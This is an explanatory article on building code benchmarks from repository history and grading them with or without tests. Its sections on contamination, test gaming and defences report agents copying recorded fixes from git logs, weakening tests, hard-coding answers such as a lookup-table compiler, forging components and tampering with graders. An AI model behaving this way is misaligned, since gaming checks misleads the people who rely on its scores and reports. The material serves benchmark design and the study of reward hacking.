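# Code benchmarks built from repository history and graded without tests

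## What a benchmark built from repository history is

A code benchmark built from repository history is a set of programming tasks taken from changes that developers made to real software. Most software projects keep a complete record of their changes. The benchmark's builder picks one change from that record, restores the project to its state just before the change, and gives a language model a description of what the developers wanted. The model writes its own version of the change, and a grader scores it. The record already contains both the task and a solution, so nobody has to invent tasks by hand.

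### How version control records a change

A repository's history is kept in a version-control program, usually Git. Its basic unit is the commit, a saved snapshot of the whole project. According to Git's documentation, a commit holds the full directory structure, the contents of every file, an author, a time, a message, and the ID of its parent commit, the snapshot just before it. An ordinary commit has one parent, while a merge commit, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more. Every ordinary commit therefore provides the project's state before and after a change, and Git calculates the difference on request rather than storing it.

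A patch is such a difference written as text. For each file, it has a header with the path and line numbers, followed by the lines to remove (marked with a minus sign) and the lines to add (marked with a plus sign). Models usually submit their answers as patches too.

A Git commit never changes after it is created, and its ID is a fingerprint of its contents, so a benchmark can identify an exact state of a project with one short string. Checking out an old commit resets the files in the working folder but leaves the later commits in storage, where a single command can display them.

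Developers who share a project usually work on a branch, a separate line of commits, rather than adding commits directly to the main line. They then open a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Collaborators comment on the changes line by line, automated checks run, and the author revises the code. Merging then adds the changes to the project. Many pull requests answer an issue, a ticket that reports a bug or asks for a feature. A merged pull request that names its issue therefore links a plain-language description of the bug or feature to the code written to address it.

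### The three parts of a task

A task consists of the repository at the base commit (its state just before the change), a description of what the developers wanted, and the recorded change (what they merged). The model gets the repository and the description, but only the grader gets the recorded change.

A benchmark of this kind can ask for something other than a patch. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) scores a model on whether it finds the right files to read. It has 427 samples from 25 repositories, each set against a frozen base commit. In one task, the model receives an edit and must name the other files that the edit affects.

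OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that the descriptions, merged code and tests in a repository's history do not always match. People write issues and pull requests to work with each other, often over a long exchange, and the developers may have settled a detail in conversation that the issue never mentions. Dropping the tests does not remove the mismatch between the description and the recorded change.

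### The SWE-bench recipe

Nearly all work in this field is based on the procedure used in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *SWE-bench* collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib, and filtered them twice.

The first filter used only the recorded history. It kept a pull request if the project had merged it, its text or commit messages linked it to an issue with a phrase such as "fixes #24", and it changed a file with a word like "test" in its path. That left 11,407 candidates. A script split each one into a patch to the test files and a patch to everything else, and the second patch became the recorded change. The description came from the text of the linked issue and any comments older than the pull request's first commit, because later comments might have given the solution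 away.

The second filter ran the code. For each candidate, Jimenez and colleagues

1. checked out the base commit and installed the project,
2. applied the test patch and ran the tests,
3. applied the recorded change and ran the same tests again.

A candidate survived only if at least one test failed before the recorded change was applied and passed afterward. Such a fail-to-pass test shows that the change did something the tests can detect. Candidates were also removed if the tests raised certain naming errors before the change, because these errors suggested that the tests called a function the developers had named in the change itself, and a solver could not guess that name. This left 2,294 tasks, whose recorded changes averaged 32.8 edited lines across 1.7 files. A model solved a task if its patch applied cleanly and all the associated tests passed, both the fail-to-pass tests and those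 that check existing behaviour.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved only 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files it saw. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified by 1 September 2026. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers checked for OpenAI in 2024, but there is clearly little room left to improve. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in July, after an audit found that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) sees a general pattern in which a fixed benchmark is widely adopted, scores approach the maximum, and a newer benchmark replaces it. The 2023 method is now mainly of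 interest as a template for building other benchmarks.

### What the recipe throws away

About one pull request in forty passed both filters. The first removed 88% of them, and the second removed four fifths of the rest. Yields varied a lot between projects. Django supplied 850 tasks, more than a third of the total, while the smaller web framework Flask supplied 11 from 2,434 pull requests.

Some of those pull requests were no loss, because they were never merged or had no linked issue to serve as a description. But requiring tests excludes many changes by itself. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that, of 1,206,315 commits in 2,168 repositories that did not come from coding agents, only 13% added or modified a test file. A rule that every change must include tests would exclude the other 87% before any attempt to build the code. That figure probably overstates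 the loss for pull requests, which bundle several commits and may keep their tests in a separate one. Some of the excluded commits presumably touch only documentation or settings and would make poor tasks anyway.

Requiring a working build adds work and eliminates more candidates. Jimenez and colleagues set up the software environments by hand, one for each release version of each project, using the project's documentation to find the right Python version and dependencies. Even so, roughly half of the candidates generally failed during installation, patching or running. A benchmark of this kind can't use a sound change if the project no longer installs. The remaining tasks tend to come from well-maintained projects whose developers write tests alongside their fixes, so scores on them are a weaker guide to performance on other code.

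The same group also gathered 19,000 pairs of issues and pull requests from 37 other Python projects to train its own models, and did not require the pull requests to change any tests. The models learned to reproduce the recorded changes. Collecting tasks without tests is therefore as old as SWE-bench, but grading such tasks is harder than collecting them.

### Contamination, runtime leakage and exploiting the grader

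A model can earn a score it does not deserve in several ways, and the remedies for them have little in common.

Contamination means that the task or its answer appeared in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a clear example. Researchers gave GPT-5.2 a task's ID and a fragment of its description, about a database query that should not happen when a user name is missing, but no code. The model named the right file and method in Django and produced the condition that the developers had added. OpenAI calls this the exact recorded change, but the model placed the condition a few lines too early, before the code that looks for the user name in a second place. A grader that compares text would probably still have scored it well.

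Runtime leakage occurs when a model finds the answer while working on the task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) asked to repair bluemonday, a Go package that cleans unsafe HTML. In this variant of the set-up, the working copy still contained the project's full history. The agent searched the log once for the issue number, opened the commit it found, and reproduced it almost line for line. The benchmark was at fault for including the answer. The agent acted without malice and did what a developer would have done. This problem hardly arose in 2023, when models saw only an issue and some selected files and could not run a search.

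Access to later repository history can raise scores substantially. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-Bench Pro fell from 57.45% to 50.58% when later history was removed from the task environments. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from commit histories.

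A model can exploit the grader without knowing the answer, by manipulating whatever produces the score. For instance, an agent might weaken a test so that its faulty patch passes. *FrogNano* (2026), which covers the training of a small coding agent, uses this example to distinguish attempted exploits from successful ones. Its grading program overwrites the edited test file, so the attempt doesn't raise the score. Agents can also try to exploit a grader they have never seen. In a transcript from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), an agent deciding whether to restore a test file considers whether the grader may have replaced the tests with its own.

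Published terminology blurs these distinctions. *FrogNano* defines reward hacking to include obtaining the recorded change through a channel that should have stayed hidden, so the bluemonday agent's search would count. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) would classify the same search as contamination, of a type in which the model acquires the data during the run. However, the paper usefully distinguishes information about the answer that arrives through training from information that arrives during the run, and it excludes gaming the grader because that involves no transfer of such information. It also notes that fixes on the training side, including writing new tasks, do nothing to stop a model from looking up the answer.

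### Four design choices against the three failures

The benchmarks of most interest here grade without tests, use no human labels for individual tasks, include only changes made after a certain date, and hide the answer during the run. These four choices serve different purposes, and not all of them are protections against cheating.

Grading without tests lets a benchmark keep many of the changes that the SWE-bench recipe discards. It also stops a model from raising its score by tampering with tests or fitting its patch to them, but it prevents no other exploit. The grader that replaces the tests is either a formula that measures closeness to the recorded change or a second model acting as judge, and a model may learn to exploit either one. A memorised or copied fix still scores well, and a closeness formula may even score it above a correct solution that takes a different approach.

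Doing without human labels saves money. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems for unfair tests and vague descriptions to arrive at 500 tasks. Skipping that review removes a check on quality and does not itself stop models from finding the answer. It helps indirectly, because cheap tasks are easy to replace with newer ones, which makes date limits practical.

Date limits protect only against contamination, and only if the change is newer than the model's training data. A model can look up a fix from last month during the run as easily as an old one. Hiding the answer can stop the model from finding the recorded change during the run, but if the project is public, the change may already have been in the training data.

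| Design choice | Contamination | Runtime leakage | Exploiting the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | No effect | No effect | Removes exploits of tests; the replacement grader is open to its own |
| No human labels | No direct effect; saves cost, so fresh tasks are cheaper | No effect | No effect |
| Date limits | Reduce it, if the change is newer than the training data | No effect | No effect |
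| Hidden answers | Little effect if the repository is public | Stop it, if later history and the web are out of reach too | Partial: the model cannot fit its patch to grading material it cannot see, but it can guess |

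## Deciding whether to grade with tests

The choice of grader comes first because it determines which changes can become tasks. There are good arguments both for grading with tests and for grading without them, but some of the best-known figures against tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

### The case for tests, and their price

Correct fixes for the same bug often look different, and a good test accepts any fix that works. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, read 251 patches from an early agent running GPT-4, all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests, and classed 91 as genuine solutions. Of these, 76 took a different approach from the recorded change and 15 covered more cases than it did, so a grader that compared text would have marked down all 91. The share of correct patches that differ from the recorded change varies with the set of bugs. Wu, Feng and colleagues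 (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite an older collection in which only 45 of 177 correct patches differed in code from the developers' version.

Tests also take little compute, usually produce the same result when rerun, and leave a log that another team can check. A failed test shows which input produced a wrong result and what that result was, which a similarity score can't do.

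Grading with tests requires a working build of every repository, and the software that reads the test results can also fail. SWE-bench uses a short program for each project to read test results from a log. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *UTBoost* that these programs mishandled entries that ran over two lines and sometimes recorded a line of commentary as the name of a test. Fixing the programs changed the test lists of 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and exposed 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as solutions.

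Requiring tests also narrows the range of tasks. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, point out that this requirement favours small, isolated bugs. Annotators estimated that about 90% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified is the most widely known evidence against tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found material flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch did not need. In 18.8%, the tests checked functionality that was missing from the description. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

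One flawed task is to make the diagram tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code, read type hints. The developers happened to add a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their new tests import it by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any of those tests can run. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed in one pull request, but the description covers only one of them.

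The 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and tests that reject correct patches cause such failures, so the sample contains more flawed tasks than a random one would. Wu and colleagues also note that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the roughly 82 flawed ones would make up 16% of the benchmark.

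Even that lower bound is above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. They read 40 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve and rejected 14. The reviewers probably used different standards for rejecting a task.

A small check in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests that narrow tests do even less harm in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers read patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of them. A narrow test gives a wrong verdict only when someone writes a correct patch that it rejects, so the number of flawed tests can be much larger than the number of wrong verdicts.

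Comparing a patch's text with the recorded change would also penalize a pylint patch that lacked `get_annotation` and a SymPy patch that left out the two undescribed fixes, so these cases are no reason to prefer it to tests. A grader has to work from the description to accept those omissions, as a judging model with a suitable rubric could.

### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro started from the whole public set of 731 tasks, which makes their rates easier to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI screened every task automatically, then reviewed the suspicious ones in two ways. Engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%), and agents under human supervision judged 200 broken (27.4%).

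In October 2026, Dan, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI published a corrected version in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They repaired 391 tasks and retired 89. They counted each of these 480 tasks once, under the defect that its main edit addressed.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Repaired | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | Tests depend on behaviour, names or files that the description omits | 119 | 22 |
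| Contradiction | The description says one thing and the tests check another | 10 | 5 |
| Solution leakage | The description gives away details of the tests or the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Insufficient tests | Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Grading program or environment | The set-up decides the score regardless of the patch | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | Other edits and removals | 15 | 6 |

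The total of 480 overstates how many tasks had faulty tests, because about half of them, 247, had a fault in the grading program or the environment. Many of those repairs only changed a script to run the few tests needed instead of the whole repository's tests. Excluding that row and the miscellaneous row leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the set. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams sorted defects differently.

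One unstated requirement came from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes. The task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the program had to use its folder's name instead. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`. The hidden test required `Sample`, because the developers' code strips the ending, but the description omitted this step. No system had solved the task, but all five did once the description included the missing rule.

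### Tests that accept wrong patches

Weak tests instead raise scores by letting incorrect code pass. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. Such gaps are hard to spot. OpenAI's engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1% in its agent-assisted review.

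The problem has been known since at least 2024. Aleithan and colleagues judged that 78 of their 251 passing patches, or 31%, had got through because of weak tests. They set aside another 82 because the issue or its comments already contained the fix, and concluded that the agent's true score was 3.97% rather than 12.47%. (The paper also gives 5.49%, but 91 sound patches out of 2,294 tasks comes to 3.97%.)

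The second exclusion contributed as much to that drop as the tests did. Brand and Denain reject this exclusion because real bug reports often suggest a fix. Removing only the weak-test cases would have left about 7.5%. Nine of the 78 also counted as suspicious because they edited different files or functions than the developers did, although this does not prove them wrong.

Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests by having GPT-4o write extra ones for each task, at about $1.60 a task. They ran the new tests on the recorded change and on model patches that had passed the original tests, and two authors examined every disagreement.

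They found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, 26 of them in Verified. In one task, the plotting library seaborn had to fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test removed values from both columns at once, so a patch passed even though it raised an error when only one column had gaps, a case the issue also asked to have handled.

The benchmark had wrongly passed 345 patches across Verified and another subset, SWE-bench Lite, counting both the log-reading errors and the patches that failed the extra tests. Nearly a quarter of the entries on the Verified leaderboard changed rank, but scores at the top barely moved. The leader's score fell from 55% to 53.6%.

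Adding tests can also create the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. Wu and colleagues describe a later project, SWE-ABS, that strengthened the Verified tests, then found that on 53 of the 500 tasks the added tests were tied to quirks of the recorded change. After those tests were corrected, the stronger suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, though some of those rejections may still be unfair.

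In another cited study, reviewers examined 77 patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the recorded change. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and could not decide on 51. For many tasks, then, the description does not specify the right behaviour, and changing the grader won't fix that.

Tests also check only a patch's behaviour. METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers were inconsistent, accepting only 68% of the human patches that their projects had actually merged. After adjusting for this, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Some rejected patches had bugs or broke other code, while others were just badly written. The models had a single attempt and no feedback, so we can infer little about what they could do with a reviewer's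 help. But the result does show that a patch can pass the tests and still be unfit to merge, which a grader that reads the code can at least try to detect.

### How a test suite becomes a target

An agent that can run the tests will tend to keep any edit that makes a failing test pass, whether or not the edit helps the user. If this happens often enough, the process selects for code that passes the tests.

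Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the effect on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two test suites. The agent can run the visible suite, which mostly checks features one at a time. The held-out suite combines the same features and adds no new requirements. The measure is a subtraction:

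gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests

Every agent scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests. The gap tended to grow with program size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case, the agent's C compiler was only a 2,900-line lookup table of precomputed correct outputs for the visible test programs. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. The search program chose between candidates by their visible scores, so it discarded the real compiler.

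Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, which is too strong because, by their own account, deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database whose features each worked alone but not together. It scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the held-out ones because of bad engineering that the visible tests didn't catch. Adding visible tests did not reliably narrow the gap. Tests that combined features cut the database task's gap from 35 points to 9 in one comparison, but richer tests widened the compiler's gap by 25 points.

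SWE-bench hides its new tests, so an agent can't fit a patch to them directly, but it can still overfit to model-written tests. In an experiment Wu and colleagues describe, 21.8% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests failed the hidden evaluation. The share rose to 25.5% after the model revised its patches against those model-written tests.

Flawed tests seem to encourage gaming too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, let them read and edit the tests, and held some tests back. On the 145 clear problems, three commercial coding agents hard-coded answers at most 2.1% of the time. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes, and each agent hard-coded answers to between two and four of them. Nine problems is a tiny sample, but the pattern is plausible, because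 an agent whose correct solution fails a test may have no honest way to pass.

Held-out tests caught the hard-coded answers that had passed the visible tests on clear problems, but three of Claude Code's shortcut solutions passed both suites because the test inputs were too alike. A model used as a judge did better, though a contest solution is far easier to judge than a change to a large repository.

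Tampering with the grading doesn't always help an agent pass. *The Verification Horizon* describes training runs in which an automated review flagged interference with the grading program in 8.25% of attempts. The flagged attempts passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. In that environment, which the developers had already hardened, the agents that tampered may mostly have been ones that were struggling.

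### What defenders of tests reply

Defenders of tests can point out that most of these faults are repairable, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 is their best evidence. Its engineers corrected the task descriptions and left the tests alone. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the recorded change added, the description had to state that behaviour without saying how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the recorded change, then wrote a solution from the new description. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. The best system scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remained.

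A grader can counter tampering by running the tests in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) instead of the one the agent worked in. The grader saves the agent's patch and applies it to the fresh container, which leaves behind anything the agent changed outside the patch. Dan and colleagues report several runs in which agents had forged a missing software component. These runs all passed in the agent's container and failed in the fresh one.

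This prevents most tampering, but a forgery inside the patch is carried into the clean copy, so the team searches for those separately. A clean copy also doesn't stop a model from reproducing a fix it remembers from training. OpenAI found that every model it tested could do this for some Verified tasks.

The reply is convincing for a benchmark with a budget for human work. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks, or about two hours per task. A builder who wants no human work on individual tasks can't do that. Repair also doesn't help with changes that never had adequate tests. The engineers wrote no new tests, so 33 of the 34 tasks with insufficient tests had to be removed.

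### A middle course

Jiang, Yap and Liang (2025), in *OSS-Bench*, kept automatic checks but dropped the requirement that each change bring its own tests. Their benchmark takes single functions from two large programs, the PHP language interpreter and the SQLite database, and asks a model to make each one safer and faster. It then puts the new function back and checks three things:

1. whether the program still compiles,
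2. how much of the project's existing test suite still passes, with about 1% of the functions replaced at a time,
3. how many memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, the checking tools report.

Each check yields a score from 0 to 100. Since code that does not compile can't pass tests, the benchmark multiplies the scores in a chain. With raw scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the chained scores are

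c₁ = s₁, c₂ = s₂ × c₁/100, c₃ = s₃ × c₂/100

and the final score is their average plus a small bonus for the number of lines changed. On PHP, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had raw scores of 92.97, 89.61 and 84.13. The chained scores are 92.97, 83.31 and 70.09, which average 82.1, and a bonus of 3.2 brings the total to 85.3.

One build serves thousands of tasks, with 10,534 functions in PHP and 7,321 in SQLite. Nobody writes tests or labels, although each new project needs its own scripts for compiling and reading logs. The memory check also adds information, because many of the errors appeared in code that had passed the test suite.

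These checks detect damage, but they can't show whether a model has fixed a reported bug or added a feature, because the project's existing tests were written before anyone requested the change. A model that returned every function untouched would score very well, so Jiang and colleagues exclude models that change too little. The bonus, however, creates an incentive to rewrite lines for no reason. The method also requires a large project in a compiled language with good test coverage (they suggest about 60%), which rules out most repositories.

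For tasks from repository history, it is useful to combine tests with a test-free grader. Where a project builds, compiling it and running the existing tests can show that a patch broke nothing obvious. A test-free grader can then judge whether the patch made the change described in the task.

### When to grade without tests

Test-free grading is the better choice when the changes being graded have no tests or the projects no longer build. It also suits a benchmark that draws fresh tasks from hundreds of repositories every few months, since building a separate environment for each would take most of the effort. It is the only option for qualities that tests don't measure, such as whether a patch follows the project's conventions. Because nobody has run the code, its scores are better for comparing models than for estimating what share of problems a model has solved.

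Tests are better when a few well-kept projects can supply all the tasks, when correct solutions vary widely, or when small differences in behaviour matter, as they do in numerical code. They are also safer if the score will be used as a training target, provided that there is a separate check for gaming. *The Verification Horizon* describes a system that kept the tests and added a model to screen out badly specified tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. The share of attempts that passed illegitimately fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share that passed legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

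When some tasks have working tests, a builder should grade those tasks with both the tests and the test-free grader, and the rest with the test-free grader alone. For the tasks graded both ways, the builder can count how often the two results disagree and read a sample of the disagreements, some of which will come from problems with the tests. The agreement rate is only a rough guide to the remaining tasks, because code changes that come with tests are not typical of those that don't.

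## Turning recorded changes into tasks without human labelling

A script can turn a project's history into tasks in six steps:

1. List the changes that the project merged.
2. Drop those with no real programming problem, such as version bumps and reformatting.
3. Drop those that are too small or too large.
4. Restore the base commit.
5. Write the description.
6. Store the recorded change apart from what the model will see.

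An invented change can show what each step does. Larder is a small Python program that keeps track of the food in a kitchen. One of its reports sorts items by expiry date and crashes if any item has no date. On 12 October 2026 the developers merged a fix, pull request 212, which puts undated items at the end. It changes 24 lines in three files:

| File | Lines added | Lines removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
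| `larder/report.py` | 9 | 3 | Sorts the dated items, then adds the undated ones |
| `larder/item.py` | 5 | 0 | Adds a helper function, `has_expiry` |
| `larder/export.py` | 5 | 2 | Fixes the same crash in the spreadsheet export |

The pull request at first changed only the other two files, and the export fix was added after a reviewer commented that the export had the same bug. The pull request has no linked issue and changes no tests, so the SWE-bench recipe would have excluded it for either reason.

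### Choosing which changes to keep

Pull requests are usually a better source of tasks than single commits, because a commit may contain half-finished work. Larder's pull request has two commits, and both are needed to fix the two crashes. A script that reads commits one at a time should skip merge commits, which mostly repeat the changes in the commits they join. If the script reads pull requests instead, it needs the merge only to find where the change starts and ends.

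Many merged changes contain nothing to solve. Bots open pull requests that raise the version number of an outside library, and a model could only guess or look up the new number. Reformatting changes many lines but not what the program does. A script can spot most of these changes from the author's name and the commit message.

*FORMULACODE* (Sehgal, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models try to make scientific Python code run faster. Other builders could adapt its rules for filtering recorded changes. The rules exclude a change if its message contains a phrase such as "revert", "bump version", "fix typo" or "formatting", unless it also contains a performance word such as "speed" or "memory". They also exclude changes that touch only tests, documentation, examples or packaging files.

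The script should drop both a revert and the change it undid, since the developers decided against that change. Git's standard revert message includes the ID of the undone commit, so the pair is easy to find. But a revert can come weeks after the original change, so a benchmark that takes only the newest changes will include a few that developers will later undo.

The right size limits depend on the grader. Sehgal and colleagues allow up to 500 files and 80,000 lines, which mainly excludes changes that their tools can't process. A judging model, or a person checking its verdicts, needs much smaller changes. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) contains 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. The median task changed 3 files and 34 lines, and the 90th percentile was 9 files and 181 lines. A cap of about ten files and 200 lines would keep most of these tasks, and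 Larder's fix is close to the median size.

### Labels that history provides for free

Different parts of the record can serve as the answers to different tasks.

| Record | Task it supports | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | Find the files to edit | Omits files the developers only read; includes incidental edits |
| Patch | Write the change | Shows one solution of several; may mix purposes |
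| Commit message | Describe a change | Often vague, or refers to things outside the code |
| Review comments | Find the fault in a draft of the change | Reviewers miss faults and also comment on matters of taste |
| Later reverts | Predict which changes will fail | Developers often repair a bad change instead of reverting it, and revert some good ones |

Larder's review comment could become a separate task, in which the model reads the first version of the pull request and has to notice the export.

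In *Long Code Arena*, Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024) built a bug-finding task from the list of files changed in each fix. The model reads a bug report and names the files that need fixing. Their filters left 7,479 pairs of bug reports and pull requests, and the median fix changed a single file. They then selected 50 good examples by hand for each of three languages, half of them from fixes that changed two to ten files.

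Removing test files from the recorded change can leave the label incomplete. Most pipelines identify test files by name and folder, but *MemDev-Bench* (2026) points out that the main program may also use a helper function in a test folder, which makes that function part of the solution. A benchmark graded without tests can keep the whole patch and mark which files look like tests.

A patch that mixes several purposes is a bigger problem. Suppose Larder's developers had also renamed a setting in pull request 212. A description of the crashes wouldn't mention the rename, so a model that fixed both crashes would still miss part of the recorded change. The safest policy is to drop such changes. *Change2Task* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) excludes any change that can't be separated from unrelated edits.

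When developers commit carefully, their separate commits may show how to divide a mixed change. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) uses these divisions as labels instead of human annotations. It takes a run of commits that one author made at most 48 hours apart, combines them into one patch and asks an agent to split it again. The method needs mature projects with tidy histories. Many projects squash each pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which erases the divisions from the main branch.

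### Restoring the code before the change

Larder's base commit is `7c1e0a4`, the state of the main branch just before the merge. A later state can reveal the answer. Bogomolov and colleagues restore the parent commit for their code-completion task because files written later may rely on the code that the model has to write. If another part of Larder started using `has_expiry` in November, the November code would reveal the helper's name and purpose.

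Some benchmark builders instead undo the change in the current code. Qi and colleagues do this so many tasks can share one working installation, but the surrounding code has often changed too much for a simple reversal. Reversing the patch directly gave a valid task for only 81 of 621 bug fixes. Their full method, in which an agent rewrites the code if simpler attempts fail, succeeded on 500.

Test-based benchmarks that rewrite today's code to undo a past change accept a task only if the tests pass on today's code, fail without the change and pass again with it. A test-free benchmark has no such check, so its builder couldn't be sure that the rewritten code contained the old bug. It also doesn't need a working installation, which is the main reason to use today's code. The original base commit is therefore the better choice unless the project's tools rule it out, as they do at Meta. *REAP*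 (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) undoes changes on current code because Meta's old build tools expire, and it drops any change that can no longer be undone cleanly.

### How many changes survive

Bogomolov and colleagues also built a benchmark for writing commit messages, and their filtering removed almost all of the commits they collected. They started with 172,000 commits from 455 repositories, each of which changed at least one Python file. Filtering by message length and format left 3,260. They wanted large changes, so they required at least 3,000 characters of changed Python code, which left 858. They then checked these by hand and kept 163, from 34 repositories.

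The last step matters most for anyone who wants to avoid human labelling, because people rejected four out of five commits that had passed every automatic filter. The standard was strict because the commit message was itself the answer: it had to describe all the changes without relying on outside information, and the changes had to be meaningful. A message used only as raw material for a description can be less complete, but this result is still a reason not to trust recorded messages as they stand.

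Sehgal and colleagues replaced the reading by hand with models and measurements:

| Stage | Changes left | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 105,074 | 766 |
| After rules on content, size and a trial build | 26,717 | 127 |
| After a model checked the purpose and extracted a description | 3,181 | 101 |
| With a reproducible installation | 1,232 | 75 |
| With a measurable speed-up and working checks | 957 | 70 |

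Fewer than one in a hundred changes survived, but a general test-free benchmark should keep a larger share because it doesn't require a working installation or a speed-up and can accept changes unrelated to performance. Sehgal and colleagues also stopped building installations early because they ran short of resources, so the drop from 3,181 to 1,232 overstates how hard installation is.

Another way to select tasks without human readers is to rank the candidates and keep the best. *CodeTaste* (2026), a benchmark of code reorganisation, starts with 5,000 commits, filters them to about 1,000 and keeps the 160 whose messages and patches a small model scores highest. It does this four times on different data and takes the best 100 of the 640. This takes little effort, but it probably favours neat changes with good messages over typical ones.

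Requiring a linked issue excludes an especially large share of pull requests. Badertdinov and colleagues started from 29.5 million pull requests, of which 8.6 million included tests. Only 805,598 of those also had a linked issue, so the requirement removed about nine out of ten. A benchmark builder who wants to keep the others has to get the task descriptions from somewhere else.

### Writing the description

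A task most easily goes wrong in its description, which can give away the answer or leave out too much for the recorded change to be inferred. The description in Larder's pull request does both: "Sorting fails when a date is missing. Added `has_expiry` to `item.py` and used it in `report.py`." It names the helper and two of the three files but omits the export, because the developer wrote the description before the review.

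Zhao, Chen and colleagues note in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) that developers often write pull request descriptions after finishing the fix, so the descriptions may describe the solution, and that many good pull requests have no description. They had a model write new descriptions from the pull requests and a set of tests. Four doctoral students checked 100 of the resulting 100,000 tasks and judged 94 valid.

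That success may not carry over to a benchmark without tests. The writing model had access to the tests, which specified the names and behaviours a solution would need. Without tests, it has to infer these requirements from the recorded change, which it must not reveal.

Badertdinov and colleagues measured how often this kind of rewriting leaks information about the solution. They had a model write 509 descriptions from pull requests that SWE-Bench Pro also uses, and a judging model compared each one with the benchmark's own task text. The new description added some implementation detail in 23.0% of cases and explicitly revealed the solution in 2.4%.

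Sehgal and colleagues give the model less freedom by requiring it to extract sentences almost word for word, and a program checks that they match the original. They use only text that existed when the developer opened the pull request, but for Larder this rule would exclude the reviewer's comment about the export. A better compromise is to let the writing model see the final patch and the review, and then to search its description for function names, file names and distinctive phrases from the patch.

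Missing requirements are harder for a program to find. Badertdinov and colleagues tested model judges on 1,699 SWE-bench issues that people had rated. The prompt they chose caught only 10% of the issues people had marked as underspecified, while the best prompt caught 40%. They chose the first because 83% of its rejections were correct, compared with 66% for the second. A builder with thousands of spare candidates should choose the second, since wrongly dropping a good task does little harm. Missing details also lead to unfair grades. In *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), reviewers rated five verdicts wrong, and all five were failing grades for patches on tasks whose descriptions omitted details of the recorded change.

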